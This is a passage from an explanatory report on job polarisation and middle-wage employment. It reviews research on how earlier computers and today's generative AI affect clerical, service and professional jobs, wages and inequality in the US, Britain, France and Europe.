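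Trade and offshoring could also have reduced middle-wage employment, and economists often separate them from technology by definition. Mishel and colleagues point out that "technology" in this research means a change in how firms produce things. If an employer moves work abroad because communications have become cheaper, economists count that as globalisation. In an earlier version of their European study, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011) estimated the effects of technology and globalisation together. They found that the replacement of routine work was the most important cause, offshoring played a role, and changes in wage-setting institutions explained little. Shifts in product demand partly offset the losses.

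The causes are hard to separate in the French evidence. After 1994, computer prices began falling faster and telephone and postal prices started to drop, just as entry into routine office jobs collapsed. Cerina and colleagues consider cheap computing and telecoms a plausible trigger but do not test this explanation. Cheap telephone calls also make it easier to run a back office abroad. In July 1993, the French government began cutting employers' social contributions for low-paid staff, which made manual workers cheaper to hire relative to clerks.

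Rising incomes, which shift spending towards services, may explain part of the growth in service jobs, but they explain the loss of clerical work less well. Goos and Manning split changes in British employment into those caused by some industries growing faster than others and those within industries. The shift towards services added clerical jobs, because service firms employ many clerks, but clerical work still declined because firms within each industry were using less of it. Craft workers and machine operators lost jobs in both ways, so the decline of manufacturing explains more of their losses than it does of the loss of clerical work.

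Growth in low-wage jobs also depended on people willing to take them. Oesch and Piccitto cite research finding that Hispanic immigrants filled two thirds of the jobs created in the bottom tier of the American labour market during the 1990s, and describe a similar role for Eastern European workers in Britain after 2004. With fewer such workers, low-wage employment might have grown less, even with the same computerisation.

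Computers are a likely cause of the decline in routine office work, particularly from the 1990s. They were one of several causes of the decline in factory work, and it is doubtful that they explain the growth in low-wage jobs.

### Wages and household incomes

If polarisation moves people out of the middle, it might also widen the gap between high and low wages. Goos and Manning estimated how much British wage inequality would have risen between 1976 and 1995 if the mix of jobs had changed but pay in each job had not. The change in the job mix alone accounts for about a third of the increase in the gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile, and about half of the increase in the gap between the median and the 90th percentile. When they let each job's median wage change as well, the figures rose to 51% and 79%.

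Care assistants' pay fell relative to clerks' pay, and this part of the British result does not fit the routine-task theory well. If employers wanted more care assistants and fewer clerks, care assistants' relative pay should have risen. Goos and Manning concluded that changes in the workforce, notably the growing number of women, could not explain polarisation.

The timing of American wage changes is a bigger problem for the theory. The gap between median and low wages widened sharply from 1979 but began to narrow after about 1987. Mishel and colleagues note that middle-wage occupations declined smoothly throughout, so their decline can't easily explain both movements. Wages in low-paid service jobs don't fit the theory either. They rose in the late 1990s, when the share of workers in those jobs was flat, and fell in the 2000s, when the share was growing. That share (excluding public safety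 workers) also rose by only 2.1 percentage points between 1979 and 2007, which is small compared with the change in the whole wage structure.

Hunt and Nunn, using 330 detailed occupations, estimate that 86% of the rise in American inequality between 1973 and 2018 took place among people with the same occupation. A chart of occupational shares can't show this. Automation could still have contributed, because machines could lower some workers' pay without changing their job titles. In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo compared workers grouped by traits such as education, age and sex rather than by occupation. They attributed 50% to 70% of the change in the American wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among groups that had specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

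Household incomes depend even less directly on the mix of jobs, because a household may have two earners, a pension or benefits. This is one reason job polarisation need not mean fewer middle-income households, as the OECD's 18-country comparison showed. A family can keep a middle income when one partner moves up from an office job or the other starts work, even if fewer clerical jobs are available to their children.

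### The bottom stopped growing

Deming and colleagues extended the usual chart of US employment shares by occupational pay to 2022. In the 2000s, low-paid and high-paid occupations both gained share and middle-paid occupations lost it. This polarisation continued from 2010 to 2016, but much more weakly. Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about two percentage points, and high-paid occupations gained slightly more than four. Polarisation gave way to upgrading because low-paid occupations began to lose share, while middle-paid occupations continued to lose it.

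The same change appears to have come earlier in Britain and France. Oesch and Piccitto found that the British job structure polarised by pay in the 1990s and early 2000s, but shifted strongly towards higher-paid jobs from 2008 to 2015. A change in occupation codes in 2011 may exaggerate the later shift. In France, between 2009 and 2019, the share of manual jobs fell by 0.09 percentage points a year and that of routine jobs by 0.27, while the share of abstract jobs rose by 0.36. Cerina and colleagues call all of 1994 to 2021 the "polarisation" period, but in their own figures the manual share stopped rising after the financial crisis.

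Growth in low-paid service work such as cleaning, food preparation and personal care stalled in the United States in the early 2010s. The pandemic then cut employment in food service and personal care, which had only partly recovered by 2024. Deming and colleagues attribute the stall mainly to rising wages for low-paid work and a shortage of workers, though technology may have had an indirect role. They cite a 2023 study by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, which found that after the pandemic, wages at the bottom rose faster than wages higher up as employers competed for staff, a pattern economists call wage compression. The combination of rising relative pay and a falling share of employment suggests a shortage of workers more than replacement by machines.

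Some of this might be a temporary effect of the pandemic, which falls within the 2016–2022 comparison. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the changes that followed the pandemic will last. But they get similar results from a separate survey that runs to 2024, so the pattern was not confined to the worst pandemic years.

Meanwhile, the decline in office work sped up. The share of Americans in office and administrative support jobs fell by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the decade to 2022. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nearly all of that acceleration happened before generative AI was widely available.

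## Does today's AI affect the same jobs as earlier computers did?

Generative AI can do much of the office work that earlier computers had already reduced. It can also write, analyse and program, which earlier computers mostly helped well-paid people to do. Most research on who is affected compares occupations by pay, so it covers middle-wage work. A little research covers mid-career posts, and hardly any covers middle management.

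### From written rules to examples

A language model learns patterns from vast amounts of text, so nobody has to specify what makes a letter persuasive or a summary clear. Polanyi's paradox, that people can't write down the rules they follow, is therefore no longer an obstacle for many tasks done in words, numbers or code. Analysts gained from computers in the 2003 task model, but an AI system that can draft the analysis might help the analyst or take over part of the job.

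Physical work is still much harder to automate. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, give the example of a plumber called to a burst pipe. A language model can arrange the visit, talk to the customer and issue the invoice, but no system in use can crawl under the sink. Gao and Huang used AI models to break 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps and grouped the steps by content. They found that planning and design was the most exposed kind of work and hands-on work with tools the least. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of which jobs computers could take over show the opposite. Part of this reversal comes from a change in what researchers count as automation. The reversal also applies only to the two extremes, and most work lies between them.

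In reinforcement learning, one of the newer training methods, an AI system attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. This works best when a computer can simulate the work and check the outcome. For *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had an AI model rate nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks on eight features, such as how easily a computer can verify the result and how soon feedback arrives. Tasks that need a body scored zero. Many tasks have results that are easy to check even though nobody could write rules for them. Bookkeeping has both clear rules and checkable results, so it is exposed to both the old software and the new AI.

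### Exposure by pay and education

In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's scores, some clerical and professional jobs are almost level.

| Occupation or group | Score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 76 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 75 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 70 |
| Data warehousing specialists | 70 |
| All computer and mathematical occupations | 56 |
| All office and administrative support | 53 |
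| All business and financial occupations | 50 |
| All construction occupations | 8 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0 |

Insurance claims clerks earn middling wages and data warehousing specialists are well paid, but their AI exposure scores differ by only a hundredth of a point. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, gives software engineers and data scientists as other examples of highly exposed, well-paid work. Power plant operators and railway conductors score low on older measures because their jobs involve little text, but they score high on exposure to reinforcement learning. AI could therefore affect some middle-wage jobs outside the office too.

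Exposure to AI now tends to rise with pay across the whole pay scale. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compared six published sets of exposure estimates and added their own. The sets published since 2020 show higher exposure in better-paid and more complex jobs. Healthcare practitioners are an exception, since many are well paid but have low exposure. According to *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), exposure to robots falls as pay and required education rise, while exposure to language AI increases.

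However, the link with pay is not very strong. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's data, the average score rises from 34 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 43 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 in the highest-paid tenth. After accounting for seniority, they find no clear relationship between an occupation's average salary and its score. Their pay data come from public professional profiles, which probably under-represent manual workers.

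Equitable Growth reports that American workers with degrees and high incomes tend to be in occupations highly exposed to AI. But higher-paid workers are more exposed to AI that helps them and less exposed to AI that does their tasks for them. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing, according to a new OECD measure that compares AI's abilities with what each occupation requires. On this evidence, clerks face a greater risk of replacement than professionals, even though AI can speed up much professional work.

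The average exposure score also varies by seniority: it is 37 for entry-level posts, about 43 for mid-level posts and 34 for executives. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave every post the score of its occupation, so a junior programmer and a programmer with ten years' experience have the same score. The pattern shows that mid-level posts are more common in exposed occupations, but we can't use it to judge whether experience protects anyone within an occupation.

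### Could AI restore middle-wage work?

In 2024, David Autor argued that AI could reverse some of the damage that computers did to middle-wage employment by letting people with some training make decisions that only experts could make before. The business news site Quartz quotes him as writing that AI "used well" could help with "restoring the middle-skill, middle-class heart of the US labor market".

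The main objection to Autor's argument is that expertise pays well because it is scarce. Suppose a legal specialist earns $60 an hour and an assistant earns $20, and an AI tool then lets an assistant with a year's extra training handle most of the specialist's cases. If that training still limits the number of applicants, the work might pay $35, making it a new middle-wage job. Former assistants would gain $15 an hour, and specialists who handle only these cases would lose $25. But if anyone can use the tool without training, competition could push pay down to about $20. And if the tool can handle the cases alone, the firm needs neither the specialist nor the assistant. Autor's argument therefore depends on AI helping assistants while their own judgement remains valuable.

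Even if this did happen, a standard polarisation chart might not show it. Its pay groups are fixed, so new legal advisers on $35 an hour could appear as growth in high-wage employment.

### Easy tasks or expert tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) present a theory of how pay changes when machines take over only part of a job. They assume that a job combines easy and difficult tasks and that each worker must do every task that a machine doesn't. The effect on pay then depends on which tasks the machine takes over.

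A loan clerk might have four equally important tasks, rated by the expertise each requires: typing in applications (1), checking documents (2), explaining terms to customers (3) and judging unusual cases (6). The average is 3. If AI takes over the typing, the average for the remaining tasks rises to about 3.7. The clerk spends more time on difficult work, fewer people are suited to the job, and pay should rise. If AI judges the unusual cases instead, the average falls to 2. More people can do the job, so employment should rise and pay should fall. A simple count of exposed tasks would be the same in both cases, because the clerk loses one task out of four in each.

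Two American clerical occupations show these patterns. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who were left with more problem-solving. Inventory clerks were left with more counting and shelving after computers took over tasks such as calculating prices and checking stock records.

| United States, 1980 → 2018 | Workers | Average real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million → 1.11 million | $13.07 → $18.17 |
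| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million → 1.48 million | $14.30 → $12.43 |

Pay rose by 39% for the first group while employment fell by almost a third. For inventory clerks, pay fell by 13% and employment nearly tripled. Neil Thompson gives taxi driving as another example in an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Drivers used to need detailed knowledge of local streets, but satellite navigation automated that expertise, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

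Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They estimated how much expertise each task required from the words in its description, assuming that specialised work uses rare words specific to a field. In occupations that came to require more expertise, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. The reverse happened in those that came to require less.

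Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the employment result. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk could do more and employers didn't need that much more accounting, even if there were plenty of qualified applicants. More accounting courses would help if the problem were a shortage of skilled clerks, but not if employers already had enough.

One of the two clerical occupations lost jobs and the other lost pay, so neither is a model for restoring middle-wage work. Autor and Thompson did find that occupations that gained tasks overall tended to both grow and pay more. Creating more middle-tier jobs with good wages may therefore require AI to add new tasks for people in these jobs, as well as make existing expert work easier.

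Early evidence on generative AI supports the part of the theory about pay. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that wages rise when AI does the less skilled parts of a job and fall when it does the specialised parts, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). A human resources specialist who no longer handles routine paperwork is an example of the first, and a junior software engineer of the second. Steele and Cruz describe the wage gains as slight.

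The evidence on jobs fits Autor and Thompson's theory less well. The theory predicts that employment should grow in occupations that lose expert tasks, as less expert workers move in. But according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the research, Klein Teeselink and Carey found that the loss of expert tasks predicted job losses as well as stagnant wages. Workers could take years to move, and job advertisements measure hiring, not the number of people employed. Still, AI that can do a job's hardest tasks may also be able to do most of its easier ones, leaving little for new workers to do.

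### When AI lowers the skill a task requires

In Autor and Thompson's theory, a job gets easier when a machine removes its difficult tasks. AI can also make a task easier while a person continues to do it. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls this "simplification" and distinguishes it from automation and from augmentation, which makes everyone faster at a task.

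Their model compares each worker's skills with the skills a task requires, on a scale of 1 to 7. They estimate that a worker who is one point short in one skill is 4.3% less productive at the task than at tasks whose requirements they meet. Suppose a report requires a verbal skill of 5. A worker who scores 4 has this penalty, and a worker who scores 5 does not. If an AI tool reduces the requirement to 4, the first worker's penalty disappears and the second worker gains nothing. When this happens across many tasks, less skilled workers become more productive in their current jobs and can compete for jobs that used to require more skill than they had.

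Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, then used language models to rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task. With moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%, for example from 5 to 3.8. The ratio falls by 13% with slow progress and 33% with rapid progress. The lowest-paid workers gain the most in percentage terms, and workers at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing.

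Augmentation and automation account for the rise in average wages. Simplification accounts for the fall in inequality, which would otherwise increase slightly. On its own, simplification reduces average wages by about 3%, because people in the model learn by doing work that stretches them, so they learn less when tasks are easier.

The forecast of higher average wages depends heavily on the cost of adopting AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to start using it, and when Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adoption, the average wage gain falls from 28% to 0.3%. The ratio between high and low pay still falls by 15%. The model also assumes that everyone chooses an occupation each year, so it offers little evidence about people who lose a job and can't find another.

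Inequality can fall without an increase in middle-wage office jobs. In the model, administrative occupations such as financial clerks decline sharply, while construction and manufacturing become more important. Relative pay often falls most in the occupations that add the most workers, as happened with inventory clerks.

### Why the same exposure can help one worker and harm another

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about low earners without relying on simplification. In its model, when AI takes over one task, workers divide the freed hours among their remaining tasks in the same proportions as before. Whether they gain depends partly on whether they were better at the task they lost or the tasks they kept.

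If *e* is the share of working time that went to the automated task, the effect of this change on the logarithm of a worker's wage is

*e* × (*s*ₖ − *s*ₐ).

Here *s*ₐ is the worker's skill at the automated task, and *s*ₖ is their average skill at the tasks they keep, both in logarithms. Suppose two clerks spend 40% of their time processing records and the rest dealing with customers. The first has a skill of 1.0 with records and 0.5 with customers, and the second has the reverse. If AI takes over the records, the effect is 0.4 × (0.5 − 1.0) = −0.2 for the first clerk and +0.2 for the second. This effect alone lowers the first clerk's wage by about 18% and raises the second's by about 22%, although their jobs were equally exposed. The model then adds the effects of productivity and prices, which are the same for everyone in the occupation.

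No survey records how skilled workers are at each task, so Freund and Mann inferred this from the jobs and wages of about 6,000 Americans between 1979 and 2018. For example, someone who becomes an economist when they could have chosen software engineering is probably not an outstanding programmer. For the AI scenario, they sorted tasks into 38 groups and assumed that AI automates the share of each group marked fully automatable in the 2023 exposure ratings.

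Moderate exposure helps workers on average because AI usually takes over a minor task and leaves them more time for what they do best. High exposure harms them on average because people tend to choose jobs that suit their skills. A records clerk, for example, probably chose the job because they were good with records, the skill AI replaces. Some of these workers can't avoid the harm by changing jobs, because their next-best jobs are exposed too. Other people gain by moving into exposed jobs. In a 2025 version of the study, Freund and Mann found that the largest gains went to people who had avoided office work because they were poor at processing information, and who could enter it once AI did that part.

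In the model Freund and Mann use, low earners gain more than high earners, though the difference from the bottom of the pay scale to the top is only a few percentage points. This happens because AI reduces the value of analytical skills, which are more common among the well paid. When they use the same model to study how tasks changed around 2000, it reproduces job polarisation. This supports the view that AI's effects could differ from those of earlier computers because AI replaces different skills.

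Without simplification, however, inequality rises slightly in Althoff and Reichardt's model and falls slightly in Freund and Mann's. A large reduction in inequality therefore depends on AI making tasks easier for people who continue to do them.

Wage data so far offer little support for the prediction that low earners will gain most. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) used German records from 2017 to 2023 and found that demand for AI skills tended to benefit expert workers and often harmed non-experts, though most of that period came before ChatGPT. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by the investment firm Apollo, reports weaker wage growth in highly exposed American occupations after 2023, especially for the lowest earners. In Britain, the pay gap between more and less exposed jobs has narrowed, but *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that the narrowing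 began in 2017, too early for generative AI to be the original cause.

### Experiments with novices and experts

The idea that AI helps less skilled workers most comes largely from experiments. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes several. In one large call centre, an AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15% overall and by about 30% among novices and less skilled staff. The most skilled staff were no faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. In another experiment, programmers finished a task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and the less experienced ones gained most. ChatGPT shortened writing time for people of all abilities, but improved quality mainly for weaker writers.

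In an experiment in Kenya, by contrast, weaker entrepreneurs who used an AI adviser had lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without one. They tended to follow generic advice that was wrong for their business, while stronger entrepreneurs picked out suggestions that suited theirs. A call-centre worker can usually tell within minutes whether a suggested reply has solved the customer's problem, but an entrepreneur may not discover for months that a price cut was a mistake. AI may therefore narrow skill gaps where workers can quickly check its suggestions, and widen them where choosing among suggestions requires expertise that novices lack.

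A smaller gap in output also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in pay. If novices can match experienced staff after a few weeks, an employer might raise novices' pay or stop paying extra for experience.

These experiments used much weaker AI than firms can now buy. The call-centre assistant used an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, and the Kenyan adviser used GPT-4, released in 2023. Both gave suggestions to a person who then did the work. Agents can carry out a whole task, so their effect on novices could be very different. A call centre that uses agents for ordinary enquiries may need people mainly for the cases the agents can't resolve, and experienced staff are likely to be better at those.

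## Has middle-wage employment fallen since generative AI arrived?

Middle-wage office work in the United States has kept shrinking since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but at about the same pace as in the decade before. Several other kinds of middle-wage work have held their share of employment. There is little sign that AI has reduced employment across the whole economy, though small losses would be hard to detect. This section compares middle-wage occupations with high-wage and low-wage ones.

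### Unemployment in exposed jobs

SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute, divided American workers into fifths by exposure to AI. It found that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen most in the most exposed occupations, so most of the rise probably has another cause.

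Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, also found no widespread displacement in payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen well behind that of their peers in other occupations.

An occupation can shrink without its unemployment rate rising. The main American household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, as *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) points out. A clerk who loses a job therefore counts as an unemployed clerk while looking for another, but not after taking a job in a shop or retiring early. The rate may also stay the same if employers stop replacing clerks who leave, which accounts for much of the decline in French office work.

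"No effect" findings can also be too imprecise to rule out a real effect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated the largest job loss compatible with such findings. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for only 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over 20 minutes for each hour of use.

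If workers in an occupation used AI for a tenth of their time, and employers used all the time saved to cut jobs, employment would fall by about 3.5%. Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison from the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre that tracks employment in occupations exposed to AI. They found no clear decline, but the margin of error included a fall of up to 3.8% in an occupation like this one. For a second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, it included a fall of up to 4.4%. So neither result rules out that employers used all the time saved to cut jobs.

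These limits depend on strong assumptions, including that AI use rises in proportion to exposure and that employment responds in the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen also made several choices about the method after seeing the results. Their calculation suggests that the data so far can rule out very large losses but not modest ones, mainly because people still used AI for so little of their work. It provides no evidence that the jobs disappeared.

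### Employment by pay group

No study seems to have tested directly for polarisation since 2022 by grouping occupations by their pay before generative AI and tracking each group's share of employment. The table uses official data to make a rough version of that comparison. It sets May 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) against the shares the Bureau published for May 2022. It ranks broad occupational groups by average pay in 2025, rather than by pay at the start of the period, as is usual.

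| Occupational groups in the United States | Average annual pay, May 2025 | Share of jobs, May 2022 | Share of jobs, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food service, healthcare support, cleaning and grounds, personal care | $37,000–$41,000 | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| Office and administrative support | $52,000 | 12.6% | 11.4% |
| Sales | $55,000 | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Protective services, construction, education | $61,000–$68,000 | 12.1% | 12.4% |
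| Business and finance, healthcare practitioners, management | $95,000–$145,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |

Low-paid services and high-paid professions both gained share while office work lost it, which looks like polarisation. But the table covers only about 72% of jobs, and those it leaves out, including factory, transport and computing work, could change the result. Sales is also hard to place in a wage tier because it combines cashiers with well-paid agents.

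The growth in low-wage employment probably has little to do with AI. Healthcare support accounts for about half of it, and the number of home health and personal care aides rose from 3.5 million to 4.3 million. An ageing population is a more likely cause than displaced clerks moving into these jobs. Food service was still recovering from the pandemic, and the May 2022 figures include some survey responses from the worst of the pandemic because each release pools three years of data.

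The loss in the middle was also uneven. Construction kept its 4.1% share, and the number of electricians rose from about 690,000 to 757,000. Education and protective services gained slightly. Average pay in all three groups is higher than in office work but below the national average of $69,770. The task theory predicts this pattern if AI or older software caused the decline in office work.

The pattern in Europe varies by country. In the UK and Ireland, vacancies for middle-wage jobs had fallen most by February 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *European Labour Market Trends* (2026), which uses advertisements on the job site Indeed. In France and Germany, high-wage vacancies were down. The steepest falls were in occupations that people can easily do from home. AI could be the cause, since most of this work is done on a computer, but the falls could also be a correction after the pandemic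 boom in remote hiring.

In the EU, Eurofound's *30 million jobs added to EU labour market over past 30 years* attributes all net employment growth after 2019 to the best-paid fifth of jobs, but that period begins three years before ChatGPT's release. In the United States, *The wage divide is widening again and AI may be to blame* (2025), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, uses job advertisements to describe strong demand for high-wage jobs and two years of falling demand for low-wage ones.

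### Clerical work and bookkeeping

Office and administrative support is the largest group of middle-wage jobs in the United States. Its median hourly wage was $22.81 in May 2025, compared with $24.51 for all jobs. The number of these jobs fell by 4.9%, from 18.67 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* to 17.75 million in May 2025. Total employment grew by about 5% over the same period.

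The share of employment is more useful for judging whether AI changed the trend. Office support made up almost 16% of American jobs in May 2013, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office and administrative support occupations make up nearly 16 percent of U.S. employment* (2014). The share had fallen to 12.6% by May 2022. The bureau's figures for the next three years are 12.2%, 11.8% and 11.4%. If the share had kept falling at its average pace from 2013 to 2022, it would have been about 11.5% in May 2025, close to the actual 11.4%.

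This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in clerical work up to that date, but it does not prove that AI had no effect. AI could have sustained an earlier decline that would otherwise have slowed as employers ran out of typists and filing clerks to cut. Pooling three years of responses also smooths the series, so a sharp fall in early 2025 would show up only gradually.

Meng and Chen used the same official data to compare employment growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Employment grew about 2.7% less in an occupation whose exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between occupations. But the difference was already about 1.6% from 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, though that estimate is imprecise. When they compared only occupations within the same broad group, such as one clerical job with another, the 2022 to 2025 difference shrank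 to 0.7%, and they could not distinguish it from zero.

The United States had 1.37 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in May 2025, with a median wage of $24.36 an hour, very near the middle of the pay scale. The number of accountants and auditors, who earn far more, rose from 1.40 million to 1.45 million in three years, so any automation of accounting had not yet reduced their numbers. For bookkeepers, it is harder to separate the effects of AI from those of older software, because financial clerks' share of employment had been falling for decades. General office clerks numbered about 2.5 million in both 2022 and 2025.

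The number of clerks can stay the same while their tasks change. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and assess which of them generative AI could speed up. Average exposure fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. It can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they change the tasks in the jobs they advertise.

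Suppose half of all job advertisements are for claims clerks, with 60% of their tasks exposed to AI, and half are for nursing aides, with 20% exposed. Average exposure is 40%. If clerks' share of advertisements falls to 40%, the average falls to 36%, even though neither job has changed. The average also falls to 36% if the shares stay the same but insurers rewrite the clerk's job so that 52% of its tasks are exposed instead of 60%. Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline in average exposure after mid-2023 to changes in which jobs employers advertised, 39.5% to changes in the jobs themselves, and the rest to the two happening together.

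High interest rates may explain the first part as much as AI does, since both could have reduced hiring in finance and technology. It is harder to attribute the changes in job content to interest rates, although an employer can rewrite a job advertisement without changing anyone's work.

Losses in exposed occupations may also fall on workers without degrees, though AI is often described as a threat to graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* attributes the decline in these occupations to young workers without a degree. In the most exposed quarter of jobs, 37% of workers do not have a bachelor's degree. The exposure of office support has risen by 41 points on average, almost as much as that of business, legal and engineering work, and clerical jobs are one of the main ways into middle-wage work for people without degrees.

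### Customer service and call centres

Customer service has lost more jobs than most other office occupations. The United States had 2.9 million customer service representatives in May 2022 and 2.6 million in May 2025, a fall of about a tenth. That drop accounts for roughly a third of the total decline in office support jobs. The job is at the lower end of the middle-wage range, with a median wage of $21.53 an hour.

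AI is a plausible cause, because chatbots can answer many customers' questions without a person. But American companies can also send this work abroad, and a job moved abroad looks the same in American employment figures as one replaced by a chatbot.

AI might even help move calls abroad. In the call-centre experiment, an AI assistant helped novices far more than skilled staff, which should make a newly trained worker in a lower-wage country a closer substitute for an experienced American one. American call-centre workers would then lose jobs because AI made workers abroad more productive, and a count of tasks that AI does alone would not capture those losses.

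### Pay in exposed jobs

Employers that need less of a kind of work might hold down pay before they cut jobs. Apollo found slower wage growth in exposed American occupations but no detectable effect on employment. Middle-paid workers were affected too. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* reports a gap of 5.4% for the second-lowest quarter of occupations by pay and 4.0% for the second-highest, with no significant gap for the highest.

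The Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth in 205 occupations since autumn 2022. In the official data, average pay in office support rose by 13% between May 2022 and May 2025, about the same as for all jobs. Averages can be misleading, because they rise when the lowest-paid people leave. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found that average real hourly pay in exposed occupations rose by about 2%, but pay for workers with the same characteristics did not change. These results differ too much to conclude yet that AI has lowered pay in middle-wage jobs.

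### What happens at firms that adopt AI

Comparing occupations tests AI's effect only indirectly, because many firms that employ people in exposed occupations may not use AI. Surveys and spending records show which firms do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms in a representative US Census survey from November 2025 to January 2026 used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when larger employers count for more. Only 2% reported reducing staff. According to SIEPR, which drew on Census data, 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, with as many gains as losses.

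Even if as many firms add jobs as cut them, total employment can change, because one bank that cuts 500 posts outweighs 50 small firms that each add two. Managers may also not know whether they would have hired more people without AI.

How firms use AI seems to matter. Bonney and colleagues found that deploying AI in business functions and investing in it for operations were associated with declines in employment, but use by individual workers was not, after controlling for the other two. A firm that rebuilds its claims department around AI may need fewer clerks than one whose clerks only use a chatbot to draft letters. But firms that were already cutting costs may have been more likely to deploy AI, so this association doesn't establish that AI caused the declines.

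Evidence from spending records is more favourable. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combines payments made through Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, with workforce records from Revelio Labs for a sample of 21,559 American firms. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Among the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, employment was about 10% higher over the next two years than at similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. The other two thirds showed no clear change. The gains included administration, finance and customer service jobs, which should have shrunk if AI were mainly replacing clerks.

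Yet a firm that has just raised money or won a large contract is likely to buy AI and hire people in the same year. Comparing early adopters with later ones reduces this problem, because both groups eventually choose AI, but it doesn't account for differences in when they expect to grow. The gains are also concentrated in the information sector. A software company hiring an office administrator because sales are rising is weak evidence of what will happen at an insurance company with thousands of claims clerks.

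Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on Danish workers' use of AI to data on their firms. According to SIEPR, they found that adopting AI changed how people divided their time and tasks, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Meng and Chen report that Humlum and Vestergaard's later work also found that a decline in Danish employment was no stronger in workplaces that encouraged AI use, which is evidence against AI being the cause.

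### How high-paid jobs can shrink within firms and grow overall

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI can replace people's work and still have little effect on total employment. The study covers American firms from 2010 to 2023, so its results are mostly about machine learning systems that predict or classify, not generative AI.

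Hampole and colleagues first used online CVs to find employees who built AI systems and to learn what those systems did. They then compared each system with O\*NET descriptions of tasks that other employees performed. For example, a developer at JPMorgan Chase described building credit risk models, which closely matched a credit analyst's task of reporting on the risk of a loan. When a task's exposure to a firm's AI was one standard deviation higher, that firm's demand for the related skills fell by 2%.

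The effect on a job depends on how exposure is spread across its tasks. Over five years, a one standard deviation rise in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of a firm's workforce by about 14.5%. When exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could spend more time on the others, and a one standard deviation rise in concentration increased the occupation's share by about 7.5%. For example, an analyst who no longer files expense reports has more time for analysis. A support agent has less to switch to if a chatbot can partly do every task in the job.

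Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so Hampole and colleagues looked for differences in adoption that had little to do with success. They identified these differences from the universities where firms had traditionally recruited. If one bank's usual university begins to produce many AI graduates and a rival's does not, the first bank can adopt AI more cheaply. Revenue, profits and employment later grew faster at firms with this advantage.

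Within firms, employment in occupations near the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid occupations. Across all firms, however, the high-paid occupations' share of employment rose slightly, because more of these jobs were at the firms that adopted AI and grew.

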